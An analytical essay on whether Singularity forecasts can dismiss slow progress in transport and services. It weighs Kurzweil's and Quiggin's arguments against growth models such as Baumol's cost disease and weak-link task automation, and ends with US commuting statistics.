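# Can Singularity forecasts ignore slow progress in transport, services and other physical work?

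## The argument that future technology makes present limits irrelevant, and the objection to it

The technological Singularity is a predicted period in which technology changes so fast that it transforms human life. Forecasts of it usually start from computing, which has grown cheaper and more powerful for decades at a pace few other industries have come near. People still sit in traffic, parcels still travel in trucks, and a haircut takes a barber about as long as it ever did. The bottleneck objection, which is an old one, is that if such activities make up much of life, slow progress in them should hold back the overall transformation. Believers in the Singularity reply with the irrelevance argument, which is that the slow activities need not speed up because people will stop needing them. They expect machines to assemble goods on the spot from atoms, making freight irrelevant, and they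 expect minds to run on computers and travel as data, so that people no longer need cars.

### What Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a quantity grows past every limit, as 1/x does when x shrinks toward zero. The mathematician John von Neumann applied the word to history in the 1950s. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave it its present sense in a 1993 essay, which the inventor Ray Kurzweil quotes at length in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). Vinge argues that animals adapt to problems, but often no faster than natural selection works, while humans can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running "what if" experiments in their heads. A machine that ran such experiments much faster than humans would have a similar advantage over us, and could work on designing a still more intelligent successor. Vinge expected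 the old rules to stop applying, perhaps "in the blink of an eye".

Kurzweil defines the Singularity more loosely, as a future period in which change is so rapid and its impact so deep that human life changes irreversibly. He derives it from what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each generation of tools helps to build the next, so progress compounds. He estimates that the rate of progress doubles every decade, and that the twenty-first century will produce roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. The growth stays finite, though it would look vertical to an unaided human. In a passage from the sequel, *The Singularity Is Nearer*, quoted by a reviewer for the Human Life Review, he ties the word to one event, the merging of human brains with AI through layers of virtual neurons in the cloud.

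He gave a date, about 2045, in a written debate with the philosopher Max More, More and Kurzweil (2002), in *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity*. The same debate contains the mathematics. Let V be the computing power that a fixed sum buys, and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that computing power is proportional to knowledge, and that new knowledge arrives in proportion to computing power:

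V = aW and dW/dt = bV, so dW/dt = abW

That is ordinary exponential growth. Kurzweil then lets spending on computers, N, grow exponentially too, which makes the growth rate grow exponentially. The roboticist Hans Moravec showed him that a small change to the model has a much more extreme result. If V rises with the square of W, both quantities reach infinity at a finite date. Kurzweil treats the version without this change as the conservative one.

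These equations have no separate term for slow physical processes. Power stations, building sites and the shipping of equipment can enter only through the constants a and b, or through N, which is assumed to grow. The model therefore can't be used to answer the bottleneck objection, because it assumes that the constants will hold. In his defence, Kurzweil writes that two world wars and the Great Depression left the underlying trends almost untouched. That is decent evidence that computing has so far advanced regardless of conditions in the rest of the economy, but weaker evidence that the rest of the economy will speed up too.

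Kurzweil expects three overlapping revolutions, in genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, to carry the change from computing into the physical world. He summarized them in a 2006 article for *The Futurist*, which Tucker introduced to the magazine's readers in *The Singularity and Human Destiny*. Genetics would reprogram the body against disease and ageing, with its full effects visible by 2020. Nanotechnology would rebuild bodies, brains and the rest of the physical world molecule by molecule. Kurzweil uses "robotics" mainly to mean strong AI, machine thinking that exceeds human thinking, and he considers it the most powerful of the three.

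The important future technology for freight and factories is nanotechnology, specifically atomically precise manufacturing, in which machines would place molecules under program control so that every atom of the product has a specified position. Kurzweil asks whether nanotechnology or strong AI will come first. Strong AI could solve any remaining design problems in nanotechnology, and nanotechnology could supply the hardware for strong AI, along with microscopic robots to scan the brains it would imitate. He expected the main nanotechnology breakthroughs around 2025, a date now past, and strong AI in 2029.

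### Six weeks for a book

The economist John Quiggin, who blogs as John Q, reviewed Kurzweil's book on the group blog Crooked Timber. The review has two versions, *Singularity draft review* (John Q, 2005) and *Singularity review repost* (John Q, 2012). The second adds a paragraph on services.

Quiggin begins by noting that his copy of the book took six weeks to arrive from its American publisher, about as long as his great-grandfather would have waited for the steamship a century earlier. Air freight would have been faster, but it would have cost as much again as the book. Over the same century, long-distance communication went from the telegraph to the Internet, where anyone could download shelves of books in minutes for a few cents.

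Quiggin generalises from this that people whose lives centre on computers have seen very rapid change, while progress outside that narrow sector "has slowed to a crawl". He writes that the average American spends more time in the car on shopping and commuting than a generation ago, and in many cases travels more slowly. The 2012 version adds that a haircut, or cooking and serving a restaurant meal, takes as long as it did 100 years ago. As a result, services employ a growing share of the workforce, which is part of a pattern economists call Baumol's cost disease. Quiggin gives no figures for these claims; the piece is a review, and he seems to expect readers to recognise what he describes.

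Tom T., who commented on the 2005 draft, objected to its opening example. He pointed out that the book was delayed by law rather than technology, since Quiggin could have had it much sooner if a local publisher had been under contract or a legal download had been available. He also doubted that air freight need be so expensive, since shops in the eastern United States sold fresh apples from New Zealand. The apples may have come by ship, so they are weak evidence about air freight. But the legal point weakens the example more than Tom T. recognized, because most of what a reader wants from a book is the text, which can be sent electronically. A reader in Quiggin's position today would have the electronic edition within a minute. For books, technology has therefore made the speed of shipping irrelevant, as the argument predicts, and this did not require nanotechnology.

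Nobody has found a way to digitize an apple as we have books. Much of the disagreement is about how many goods and services can be digitized.

Quiggin complains that advocates of the Singularity ignore the slow sectors or brush them aside. He says they believe that advances in nanotechnology, biotechnology and information technology will make existing limits irrelevant. On this view, slow cars do not matter if people can upload their brains into computers and transmit them at the speed of light, and neither does the transport of goods if people can assemble whatever they want, wherever they want it, from raw atoms. Quiggin does not name or quote any advocate, and the argument he attributes to them does not cover haircuts or restaurant meals.

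### How much of the reply is Kurzweil's

Kurzweil certainly makes the general argument that future technology will remove present limits. Early in the book he warns against extending one trend into the future as if nothing else will change. His example is the worry that radically longer lives would exhaust the world's resources. He says people who worry about this overlook nanotechnology-based devices that in the 2020s will make almost any physical product from inexpensive raw materials and information. In the chapter on the effects of the Singularity, he predicts that any product will cost pennies per pound plus the cost of the information, and that small, cheap factories will be spread widely across the world. He expects nearly all the value of clothes, food and energy to lie in their designs by the late 2020s. This is close to the idea of making goods from raw atoms that Quiggin discusses.

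The match is poorer for transport. Near the end of the book, Kurzweil answers the computer scientist Jaron Lanier and others who blame "lock-in", the idea that old technology is hard to replace because society has sunk so much money into roads, vehicles and fuel supply. Kurzweil concedes that transport has reached a plateau but denies that lock-in is the main cause, because the Internet also needs an enormous infrastructure and keeps growing. He suggests that transport has stalled partly because communication has taken over many of its purposes. Virtual meetings and electronic documents, he says, now meet most of the needs that once required his own colleagues or their packages to travel.

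So far this is a mild form of the irrelevance argument, but he also predicts that transport itself will speed up. He expects cheap solar cells and fuel cells to power it, and nanotechnology to build flying machines for almost nothing beyond the cost of the design. Small ones will deliver packages directly within hours, without a shipping company, and larger ones will carry people. He says energy and transport will "effectively become information technologies", with price-performance doubling every year.

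Kurzweil's future therefore still includes moving packages. The claim that transport will become a fast-improving sector is easier to check than the claim that it will stop mattering, because anyone can measure whether sending a parcel gets cheaper and faster each year.

No one travels as data in that passage either. The magazine article presents a software-based existence as a way to live longer, with people storing the patterns behind their knowledge, skills and personality as a backup. Running a detailed computer model of a particular brain is called whole brain emulation, and once a mind is a file, sending it somewhere is an obvious next step. Quiggin therefore has a basis for attributing the idea to his opponents, though he seems to have inferred it on their behalf. For meeting people at a distance, Kurzweil relies on virtual reality, which requires far less progress in neuroscience.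 He thinks it will make office buildings and cities obsolete.

Kurzweil also has an answer on services, which the advocates Quiggin discusses lack. He expects machines to do virtually all routine physical and mental work within a couple of decades, and personal services to move largely into virtual reality once it reaches all the senses. It is easy to picture this for a lesson or a legal consultation, but a haircut in virtual reality would not change a person's real hair, at least until the 2040s, when Kurzweil expects people to change their physical bodies at will.

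A reviewer on the forum LessWrong, in *Review of Kurzweil The Singularity Is Near*, accuses Kurzweil of choosing examples that fit his law and leaving out technologies that broke it. The lock-in passage weakens that charge slightly, because the book does discuss transport, though as a difficulty to explain and hundreds of pages after the charts of computing power.

### Does the slower hold back the faster?

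Others had made the same point before Quiggin, including some who were friendly to the idea of a Singularity. Max More is a transhumanist, who hopes that technology will carry people beyond their biological limits. In 1998 he argued against Vinge that the world should expect a "surge", meaning a fast acceleration without a sudden break. A machine that thinks like a human but much faster must still run experiments and wait for the results. To change anything outside itself, it needs money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would work mostly at the pace of slower organisations. More also noted that businesses had used computers for decades before anyone could see much gain in productivity.

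More argued that physical change would take time unless full-blown nanotechnology and robotics arrived before superintelligence. He therefore accepted the core of the irrelevance argument, but only if the technologies arrive in that order.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, writing in the same year, thought the order mattered less because either technology would fairly soon lead to the other. A superintelligence should be able to develop nanotechnology quickly. Nanotechnology would make it easy to build hardware beyond the brain's capacity. Software to match that hardware might follow within a few years, and if it didn't, engineers could upload outstanding human brains and run them fast. Bostrom did not think nanotechnology would be a Singularity by itself. He thought designing complex machines atom by atom would be an enormous job, and that several years would pass before nanotechnology made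 most things.

If Bostrom is right, the limits More describes would slow progress only until a superintelligence got nanotechnology working. Bostrom's view that this would happen "quickly" rests on a judgement about how much of the work is thinking, and neither he nor More estimated how long it would take. More's point about experiments still applies during that time. A superintelligence with a design for a molecular factory would have to order instruments, wait for reactions to finish and find out why the first version failed, which may take months or decades.

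Also in 1998, the economist Robin Hanson doubted that thinking was the bottleneck. The computer scientist Hal Finney had imagined new ideas leaving the laboratories faster than society could absorb them. Hanson replied that there had always been more ideas than anyone could carry out, and that the rate at which an economy absorbs change had long limited growth. On this view, a surge of new ideas would mostly add to the number waiting to be carried out.

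More returned to the subject with Kurzweil in 2002. Different parts of technology and society advance at different rates, he wrote, "with the slower holding back the faster". Steel mills, electricity and the telephone each took decades to have a wide effect after they were introduced. Fuel cells were invented long before there was a market for them. He had watched companies buy good software for managing customers and then fail with it because nobody redesigned the work or the employees' incentives around it. He admitted that he could not model these delays, which might last two years or twenty.

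Kurzweil accepted that rates of progress differ but denied that slow areas hold back fast ones. He argued that some people still plough with oxen, and this has not appreciably slowed Intel's design of microprocessors. He expected organisations that cannot master change to lose out to those that can, and he compared cultural and religious resistance to stones in a stream, which the water flows around. He also claimed that the time from invention to wide adoption was shrinking. He conceded that technologies other than information technology grow at a lower exponential rate, and he estimated that software productivity doubles about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubles roughly every year.

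The example of farmers who plough with oxen is weak because Intel buys nothing from them, so their slow methods cannot hold it back. Intel does buy buildings, electricity, water, chemicals and very large machines that have to be made, shipped and installed. A slow sector holds back a fast one when the fast one depends on it, and More and Kurzweil never list what computing depends on. The comparison to stones in a stream has the same flaw, because water can go around a stone only where there is another path.

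More's best guess for the Singularity was around the middle of the century, and Kurzweil calculated that their forecasts might be only five years apart. Their dispute over the bottleneck objection was about how long the Singularity would be delayed. Quiggin goes further and questions whether the rest of the economy will speed up at all.

### What the irrelevance argument has to assume

With the exchanges laid side by side, the argument turns out to need four premises:

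1. The technology works, at a cost that makes it worth using.
2. It replaces enough of the activities that are slow today.
3. Once it is running, it needs little from the slow sectors.
4. It arrives on time, even though the slow sectors must help to develop and build it.

Any one of these can fail while the others hold. Even if atomically precise factories made every product for pennies a pound, hairdressers, nurses and teachers would still work at their old speed unless some other technology replaced them, so the argument would fail on coverage. If the factories could make anything but each needed purified feedstock, a lot of electricity and land with road access, the economy would have replaced one set of slow suppliers with another. Kurzweil addresses some of this with cheap solar power and inexpensive raw materials, so his case for manufacturing depends on his case for energy.

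The premise about timing concerns the period before the technology exists, while the premises about whether it works, how much it replaces and what it consumes concern a world that already has it. A reader could agree with Kurzweil on those three and still reject 2045, because people have to build the first molecular factory in the present world, with its trucks, planning offices and six-week deliveries. These limits still apply during that work, even if the technology later makes them irrelevant. More's exception and Bostrom's reply to the question of order are both about this premise, and so, in effect, is Hanson's remark about absorption.

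A forecaster who gave each premise an 80 percent chance and treated them as independent would give the whole argument a 41 percent chance. The premises are not really independent, though, because an AI able to design a working molecular factory in a month would make every one of them more likely. This is why believers emphasize AI so much. The premises can also be partly true. A technology that replaced half of the slow activities ten years late would fall short of Kurzweil's forecast but still transform the economy.

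Quiggin mainly disputed the first premise. He wrote that nothing from recent biotechnology compared with penicillin or the Pill in medical and social impact. Nanotechnology, in his view, had produced a lot of hype, and the label had stretched to cover ordinary electronics at very small scale. He saw no visible products from the atomic-level engineering that the engineer Eric Drexler had promoted since the 1980s. The only part of Kurzweil's case he thought worth taking seriously was the appeal to Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip.

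Quiggin took the argument seriously. By his figures, productivity in communications had grown by 4 or 5 percent a year for decades, and around 1990 the rate jumped to 70 percent for anything that could be digitized. At that rate, output grows about fourteenfold in five years. A slow sector can therefore become a fast one, as Kurzweil predicts for energy and transport, but he and Quiggin disagree about how many sectors can make the change. Quiggin thought the outcome for the economy as a whole would depend on how strongly demand for computing responds to its falling price.

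In the 2012 version, as in the draft, he is "unconvinced that the Singularity is near". For now he regards it as science fiction, and he recommends a novel by Charles Stross. But unlike most of Kurzweil's critics, he does not rule out that information technology will spread through large parts of the economy and bring growth faster than any on record. He argues that even a small probability of such growth would change the expected return on investments and would be worth planning for.

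## What growth theory says about slow sectors

More and Kurzweil disagreed about whether slow sectors hold back fast ones, and neither had a way to calculate the answer. Economists have had one since 1967, when William Baumol published a small model of an economy in which only some kinds of work become more productive. Others have since applied his reasoning to AI, several of them in 2026, and their results range from growth of 2.5 percent a year in 2075 to infinite output within six years. Most of this gap comes from a few simple assumptions.

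### Baumol's two sectors

Baumol imagined an economy with two sectors, in which labour is the only input. In one of them, say car-making, an hour of work yields more every year. In the other, say haircuts, it yields what it always did. (Whether real services are this stagnant is a matter of measurement. Baumol simply assumed it.)

Workers can change jobs, so car factories and barbershops have to pay roughly the same wage. Suppose productivity in the factories grows at a rate r, and wages grow with it. The labour cost of a car then stays constant, because higher output per hour offsets higher pay. Barbers' pay also has to grow at r, or they would leave for the factories. But barbers cut no more hair per hour than before, so the labour cost of a haircut grows at r indefinitely, an effect known as Baumol's cost disease.

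The effect on growth depends on what people buy. If they give up haircuts as the price rises, the slow sector shrinks and soon stops mattering to overall growth. If they keep buying cars and haircuts in the same proportion, the car factories need fewer and fewer workers, and the rest become barbers. Employment shifts toward the sector without progress, and growth in the whole economy slows toward zero. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, a 2019 chapter that builds on Baumol, point to the same shift in real economies. Agriculture's share of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces in a year, is heading toward zero, and so is manufacturing's in many countries.

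The fixed-proportions case is easy to work out. Let the slow sector take a share s of all labour at the start, and let productivity in the fast sector rise by a factor g. A unit of the combined bundle still needs s hours of slow work, but only (1 − s)/g hours of fast work. Relative to the start, output is

Y = 1 / (s + (1 − s)/g)

As g grows without limit, the second term in the bracket vanishes and Y approaches 1/s. If the slow share s is 20 percent, even infinitely productive factories make the economy at most five times as rich.

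This is a ceiling on the level of output, and an economy can approach it very fast. If g doubles every year, output rises by 67 percent in the first year, 50 percent in the second, 33 percent in the third and 20 percent in the fourth. By then output is four times its starting level, and 80 percent of workers are in the slow sector. After ten years output is within half a percent of the ceiling. At 2 percent annual growth, the same fivefold gain would take about 81 years. Someone living through that decade might reasonably call it a singularity, at least for the first five years. So even the harshest version of Baumol's model permits a temporary burst of growth.

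### Essential and replaceable inputs

Fixed proportions are an extreme assumption, since most people can make some adjustment when a price rises. Economists measure how much with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If the price of haircuts relative to cars rises by 1 percent, the ratio of haircuts to cars that people buy falls by σ percent. A common way to write the output of an economy with slow output S and fast output F is

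Y = [a·S^ρ + (1 − a)·F^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

and a is the weight on the slow sector. To see what σ does, hold S fixed and let F go to infinity.

If σ is below one, ρ is negative, so F^ρ shrinks toward zero as F grows. Y then approaches a^(1/ρ)·S, a finite amount that depends only on the slow sector. If σ is above one, ρ is positive, and both F^ρ and Y grow without limit. If σ is exactly one, the function becomes S^a·F^(1−a), known as Cobb–Douglas. Y again has no upper limit, but each doubling of F less than doubles Y.

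An elasticity below one still allows some substitution. As the price of haircuts rises, people buy fewer, but the drop is proportionally smaller than the price increase, so haircuts take up more of their spending.

The height of the ceiling also depends on whether the people whom machines replace can do the slow work. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, calculate the gain from infinite productivity in some tasks when everyone else stays put. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, has a matching formula in which labour moves to the tasks that still need people. It describes AI research, but the algebra carries over to a whole economy. The maximum gain is (1/s)^(σ/(1−σ)) if workers stay and (1/s)^(1/(1−σ)) if they move. For a slow share of 20 percent in an economy that starts with labour alone, that gives:

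| Elasticity σ | Maximum output if workers stay | Maximum output if workers move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1× | 5× |
| 0.3 | 2× | 10× |
| 0.5 | 5× | 25× |
| 0.75 | 125× | 625× |

The second column of results makes the optimistic assumption that workers who change sectors are as productive as those already there. The fivefold limit is therefore the lowest ceiling for an economy that can retrain its workers, and near the middle of the range for one that can't. Mobility also matters in a projection of AI's effects across 65 American industries. *Aggregate Productivity Gains from Artificial Intelligence* (Filippucci, Gal and Schief, 2026) estimates that AI could add up to 0.9 percentage points a year to productivity growth over a decade. In its model, the Baumol effect reduces this gain only slightly if labour and capital can move freely between sectors, or if buyers substitute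 readily enough between them.

### The irrelevance argument as a claim about inputs

Growth theorists can easily express the claim that future technology will make freight and cars irrelevant. They can raise σ, the elasticity of substitution, on the grounds that people will come to accept virtual visits in place of real ones. Or they can leave σ unchanged and introduce a new way to do an old task, which fits atomic assembly better.

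Jones and Tonetti treat invention in this second way. A task in their model is something people have always needed done, such as tilling the soil. The methods change, from hand tools to an ox and plough to a satellite-guided tractor. Methods for the same task are perfect substitutes, so people use the cheapest, while the tasks themselves remain complements, with σ below one. Supplying a customer with a product would be such a task. Trucks and ships are methods for it, and a machine that assembles the product on the spot would be another. Freight would then no longer be an essential input, even though people would need their goods as much as ever. Being present in a distant city is also a task, and flying there or transmitting a mind there would be methods for it.

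Aghion and colleagues suggest that nanotechnology that builds goods from molecules or atoms might one day automate all manufacturing, and they ask whether AI could do the same for many services.

So the argument's logic is sound, and the dispute is over how much slow work would remain. With fixed proportions, cutting the slow share from 20 percent to 10 raises the ceiling from five times the starting output to ten, and cutting the share to 1 percent raises the ceiling to a hundred times. Any work that remained slow even with an assembler, such as nursing and teaching, would set the new ceiling.

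### What it takes for growth to explode

The chapter by Aghion and colleagues contains the basic task model behind much of the later work. Each task needs either labour or, once someone has automated it, capital, meaning machines, buildings and software. The elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one, so more of one task cannot easily make up for less of another. In the chapter's simulation, firms automate a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year, approaching full automation without reaching it. Growth settles at a steady 2 percent a year instead of accelerating, and capital's share of income settles at about a third, leaving the rest to wages, even when machines do almost everything. The few remaining human tasks are essential and expensive, so most spending still goes to them.

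To get an explosion, the authors have to change something:

- If machines take over every task in producing goods, output becomes proportional to capital, and the growth rate itself climbs for as long as technology improves. Output stays finite at any given date. The authors think this is what Kurzweil expects.
- If machines take over every task in research, output can become infinite at a finite date, which is how they read Vinge. In its simplest form, technology A follows dA/dt = A^(1+φ), and the explosion needs φ to be positive. If good ideas become harder to find quickly enough, φ is zero or negative and there is no explosion. Machines may search better than people, but they search the same stock of possible ideas.
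- If the elasticity is exactly one, automating a large enough part of the tasks is sufficient. Output can become infinite with machines doing only half of the tasks in production and half in research. (The published proof had a wrong step, which the economist Phil Trammell found and repaired.)
- If the elasticity is above one, piling up capital is enough under fairly general conditions, without any automation at all.

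They treat an elasticity below one as the natural case partly because of the last result. This seems reasonable, at least for the tasks and technologies of past centuries, because economies accumulated capital throughout that time without explosive growth.

The paper also models superintelligence, with separate levels of productivity for mental and physical tasks. An AI that improves itself can raise mental productivity to infinity, yet output may rise only modestly because physical tasks are essential. This is close to More's position in 1998. But if the AI also does research on physical tasks, and more intelligence always means faster progress there, physical productivity and output explode too, as Bostrom replied. In a footnote, the paper instead sets a fixed maximum on physical productivity, which prevents it from exploding however intelligent the AI becomes.

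Algebra can't show which equation is right, but the paper offers a warning from experience. Between a British codebreaking machine of 1943 and a Chinese supercomputer of 2016, calculating speed rose by a factor of about 10^11. Over the same period, power plants became only modestly more efficient, and they face Carnot's theorem, which caps the fraction of heat that any engine can turn into work. Economic growth did not accelerate. The paper argues that growth depends on what is "essential but hard to improve". The example is weaker evidence than it seems, because even a very fast calculator could not do research on power plants. Still, it shows that one input can improve enormously without accelerating economic growth.

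### How weak the links are

Jones and Tonetti tried to quantify this with American data. Charles Jones also co-wrote the earlier chapter, so the two works are not independent. They call tasks "weak links", because a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, and set σ at 0.3.

Part of the evidence for that figure comes from studies of how easily firms substitute capital for labour. In a survey of many such estimates, the mean was 0.3, and recent studies range from about 0.4 to 0.7. Substitution between tasks should be harder still, because these estimates also include firms shifting tasks from people to machines. The rest of the evidence comes from computing. A chip today has 50 million times as many transistors as one from the 1970s, yet computers' share of income in American business rose only from 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent. The price of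 computing fell faster than its use grew, as one would expect if people need other things to go with it.

A remaining weakness of the formula is that it keeps σ the same however extreme prices become, while the data cover only prices people have faced. If a haircut cost a month's pay, many people might learn to cut their own hair, so σ might be different at such prices.

The historical part of the paper gives more support to believers in the Singularity than its subtitle, *How Weak Links Tame the Growth Explosion*, suggests. Total factor productivity growth, the part of growth that more labour and capital do not account for, averaged 1.2 percent a year in American private business from 1950 to 2023. People hardly improved at given tasks over that period. A graduate today without a computer probably inverts a matrix about as slowly as one in 1950. Machines improved at least 3.6 percentage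 points a year faster than people did. But by the paper's calculations, 87 percent of the productivity growth would have disappeared if firms had used those improving machines only for the tasks already automated in 1950. On this account, most progress over at least 70 years has come from replacing slow human methods with machines in one task after another, which is an everyday form of the irrelevance argument.

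The figures are less certain than they look because they rely on ChatGPT's estimates of how much of each industry firms had automated. Its research tool listed the tasks and labelled them decade by decade, a method the paper itself calls a "heroic measurement". If the true rate of automation was half of what ChatGPT reported, the machines' advantage in private business drops from at least 3.6 points a year to at least 0.1.

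The same model implies that even infinite productivity in some kinds of work would raise GDP only modestly. Software makes up about 2 percent of American GDP, and making it infinitely productive would raise GDP by about 2 percent if σ were 0.5, and by less if σ were 0.3. If AI became infinitely productive at all mental work, which the paper takes to be half of labour income and so a third of GDP, GDP would rise by just under a fifth at σ = 0.3. This assumes that the displaced office workers do nothing else. If they could move to the remaining tasks, the gain in a labour-only economy would be nearly 80 percent, which is still far from a singularity.

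In Jones and Tonetti's model of the coming decades, automation produces ideas and ideas produce more automation. If AI continues the pattern of the past, growth reaches 2.5 percent a year by 2075. If AI makes the entire economy behave like the computer industry, where firms automated quickly and machines improved very fast, incomes become infinite around 2060. Even then, growth doesn't explode until machines take over the last weak links. Jones (2026) also argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that the large gains come late. A computer can invert matrices very quickly, for example, but someone still has to decide which matrix to invert.

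These dates are sensitive to the paper's assumptions. The paper is marked as preliminary, and *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026), an essay from earlier the same month, quotes much slower results from it: output 4 percent higher by 2040, and a growth explosion that might be detectable some time after 2100. The paper's fastest scenario has growth of 13 percent a year by 2040, but in *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor expects at least 30 percent, because he thinks automation will come sooner than Jones and Tonetti are willing to imagine. Much of his disagreement is about the speed of automation, though he also disputes how much the weak links will constrain growth.

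### Tasks that stay human

Pascual Restrepo's 2025 paper *We Won't Be Missed* starts from a stronger assumption, that AI can do any human task given enough computing power. According to Bara's summary in *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025), Restrepo separates bottleneck work from other work. A task is a bottleneck if output can grow without limit only when either the amount of the task done or the value of doing a little more of it also grows without limit. Other work can stay scarce, and the value of doing more of it can stay limited, while output keeps growing. In Restrepo's model, machines eventually do all the bottleneck work, wages settle at the cost of the computing needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income falls toward zero.

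This suggests another way for a slow activity to become irrelevant to growth. If even very rich people would pay only a limited amount for one more haircut, haircuts are not a bottleneck in Restrepo's sense, and the economy can keep growing without automating them.

Bara's extension adds physical tasks and relies on a paradox described in the 1980s by Hans Moravec, the roboticist who corrected Kurzweil's equations. Walking and handling objects are easy for people but very hard for machines, while mathematics is often the reverse. Bara assumes that physical tasks require much more computing power than mental ones, and that some require an infinite amount. If the requirements are finite and computing power keeps growing, machines eventually take over, as in Restrepo's version. If even one essential physical task requires infinite computing power, or if the world's computing power stops growing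 at too low a level, people permanently keep a positive share of income.

In Bara's numerical example, computing power grows by about 22 percent a year, and machines take over the mental task after 11.5 years and the physical one after 92. These dates deserve little weight because the example starts from 10^22 operations a year, while the same paper puts the world's AI capacity at about 10^22 operations a second, some 30 million times as much. Starting from the higher figure would cut the 92 years to about six, though the example assumes a workforce of only half a million people.

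Bara sets the elasticity of substitution, which measures how well mental work can replace physical work, at one. Output then has no ceiling, even if people do the physical task forever. If each kind of work has a weight of one half and computing power grows at 20 percent a year, output still grows at about 10 percent. With an elasticity of 0.3 and no improvement in the human task, growth would fall towards zero. Growth here depends most on the elasticity, and Bara assumes its value.

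### Automation that outruns the bottleneck

The ceilings on output described so far assume a fixed set of slow tasks. If that set keeps shrinking, the ceiling keeps rising, and output can grow without limit even though some slow tasks always remain. When the human share of tasks falls by x percent a year and workers move to the remaining tasks, the ceiling rises by about x/(1 − σ) percent a year.

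Jones and Tonetti estimate that American business automated 1.7 percent of its remaining human tasks each year. With σ at 0.3, that raised the ceiling by about 2.4 percent a year, which is an ordinary growth rate. Bayesian Investor's forecast would require the ceiling to rise by 30 percent a year if people got no better at the tasks they kept. Firms would then have to automate about a sixth of the remaining human tasks every year, around ten times the historical pace.

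*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) argues that such an acceleration could reinforce itself. Its model of a network of research sectors has two feedback loops. Progress in one sector makes research in the others more productive, as when better chips help software and better software helps chip design, and higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the tendency of ideas to get harder to find. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, full automation of software research plus only 5 percent automation in other sectors produces a singularity within six years. The paper reports that bottlenecks do not change this result if automation of tasks advances fast enough.

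*Bridging Distant Ideas* (Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci, 2026) contrasts this result with the weak-link papers. The forecasts do differ, but the conditional claims are compatible, since Jones and Tonetti also get an explosion when automation proceeds fast enough. They mostly expect automation to be slow because it has been slow so far, while Davidson and colleagues extrapolate from AI, where progress has been faster.

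For AI research with a fixed amount of computing power, Tadepalli shows that "fast enough" requires AI to improve in both capability, the share of research tasks it can do at all, and efficiency, the amount of work it gets from each unit of computing on those tasks. Efficiency gains alone are limited by the tasks that only people can do, while capability gains alone spread the same computing power over more work. Each has a rate of return to research effort, which must exceed one for progress to accelerate on its own. Tadepalli estimates these rates at 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, both with wide uncertainty, and an explosion occurs in 49 percent of simulations that vary the uncertain inputs. The model leaves out the computing power that experiments need, so it does not address More's objection that a fast mind must still wait for its results. It also leaves out trucks, power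 stations and every other physical part of the economy.

Other recent papers look at where the feedback loops might break. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) considers research that still needs people, computing power or data, and lets higher output pay for more computing power and data. *Data-Driven Automation* (2026) gives data a larger role. Data do not wear out as machines do, and combined with growing capital they can make output infinite in finite time. William Nordhaus found a similar singularity in 2021 by assuming that capital substitutes easily for labour, an assumption the newer model does not need. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, raises a problem that automation cannot remove. A second identical research team may repeat the first team's discoveries, whereas a second identical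 car factory doubles the output of cars.

Faster research can also make invention less profitable. Bazzichi and colleagues point out that when AI speeds up everyone's research, each invention earns money for a shorter time before a rival replaces it. Past a certain level of automation, firms in their model may switch from radical ideas to small improvements. Aghion and colleagues describe the limiting case, in which inventions follow each other so quickly that paying human researchers yields no profit and growth tapers off.

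### Whether GDP is the right measure

All these models forecast output, while the Singularity is a prediction about human life. Rapid change in human life may not show up as rapid growth in output, because real GDP growth weights each product by its share of spending. When a product becomes very cheap and people do not buy proportionally more of it, its share shrinks and further progress in it adds little to GDP growth, as has happened with computing.

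The weighting is sensible for judging small changes. A person who already has more computing power than they can use gains little from twice as much. But spending on a product is a poor measure of what people would lose without it. A downloaded book may add less to GDP than the parcel it replaces, which took six weeks to arrive. A pill that cured ageing and cost a few cents would add almost nothing to GDP directly, but most people would say it had changed human life. For changes of this sort, slow growth would be poor evidence against Kurzweil. GDP can also mislead in the other direction, if it soars because machines are building more machines while people's lives stay much the same.

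The bottleneck objection also concerns how people spend their time, which can be measured without GDP. In the fixed-proportions example, output rises fivefold within about a decade, but nearly everyone ends up in the slow sector, working no faster than before. A Singularity believer could cite the fivefold gain without contradicting Quiggin's point about the barbers, since both describe this economy correctly. However, the irrelevance argument predicts that people will spend less time driving, delivering and waiting for deliveries because they no longer need to. Researchers can check this directly with surveys of time use and employment.

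## What happened to transport and services as computing improved

Government statistics now cover most of Quiggin's claims about slow progress in cars, restaurants and haircuts. They support him on driving and come close to supporting him on restaurants, but they appear to contradict him on haircuts.

### Time on the road

*Summary of Travel Trends* (Bricka, Reuscher and colleagues, 2024) reports that the average US driver spent 49 minutes a day driving in 1990 and 62 minutes in 2001, the year of the last national household travel survey before Quiggin's review. These figures cover all private driving, while Quiggin had only shopping and commuting in mind. The average one-way commute rose similarly, from around 22 minutes in 1980 to 27.1 in 2018, according to census figures that Autoblog (2019) reported. The Census Bureau (2021) announced a record of 27.6 minutes for 2019.

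He was right about speed too. According to Transport Geography's *Home-to-Work Commute Profile, United States, 1977-2024*, commutes got faster for most of the twentieth century as bicycles, public transit and cars spread, even though homes moved farther from workplaces. From the 1990s, congestion reduced average commuting speed until the pandemic took some commuters off the road.

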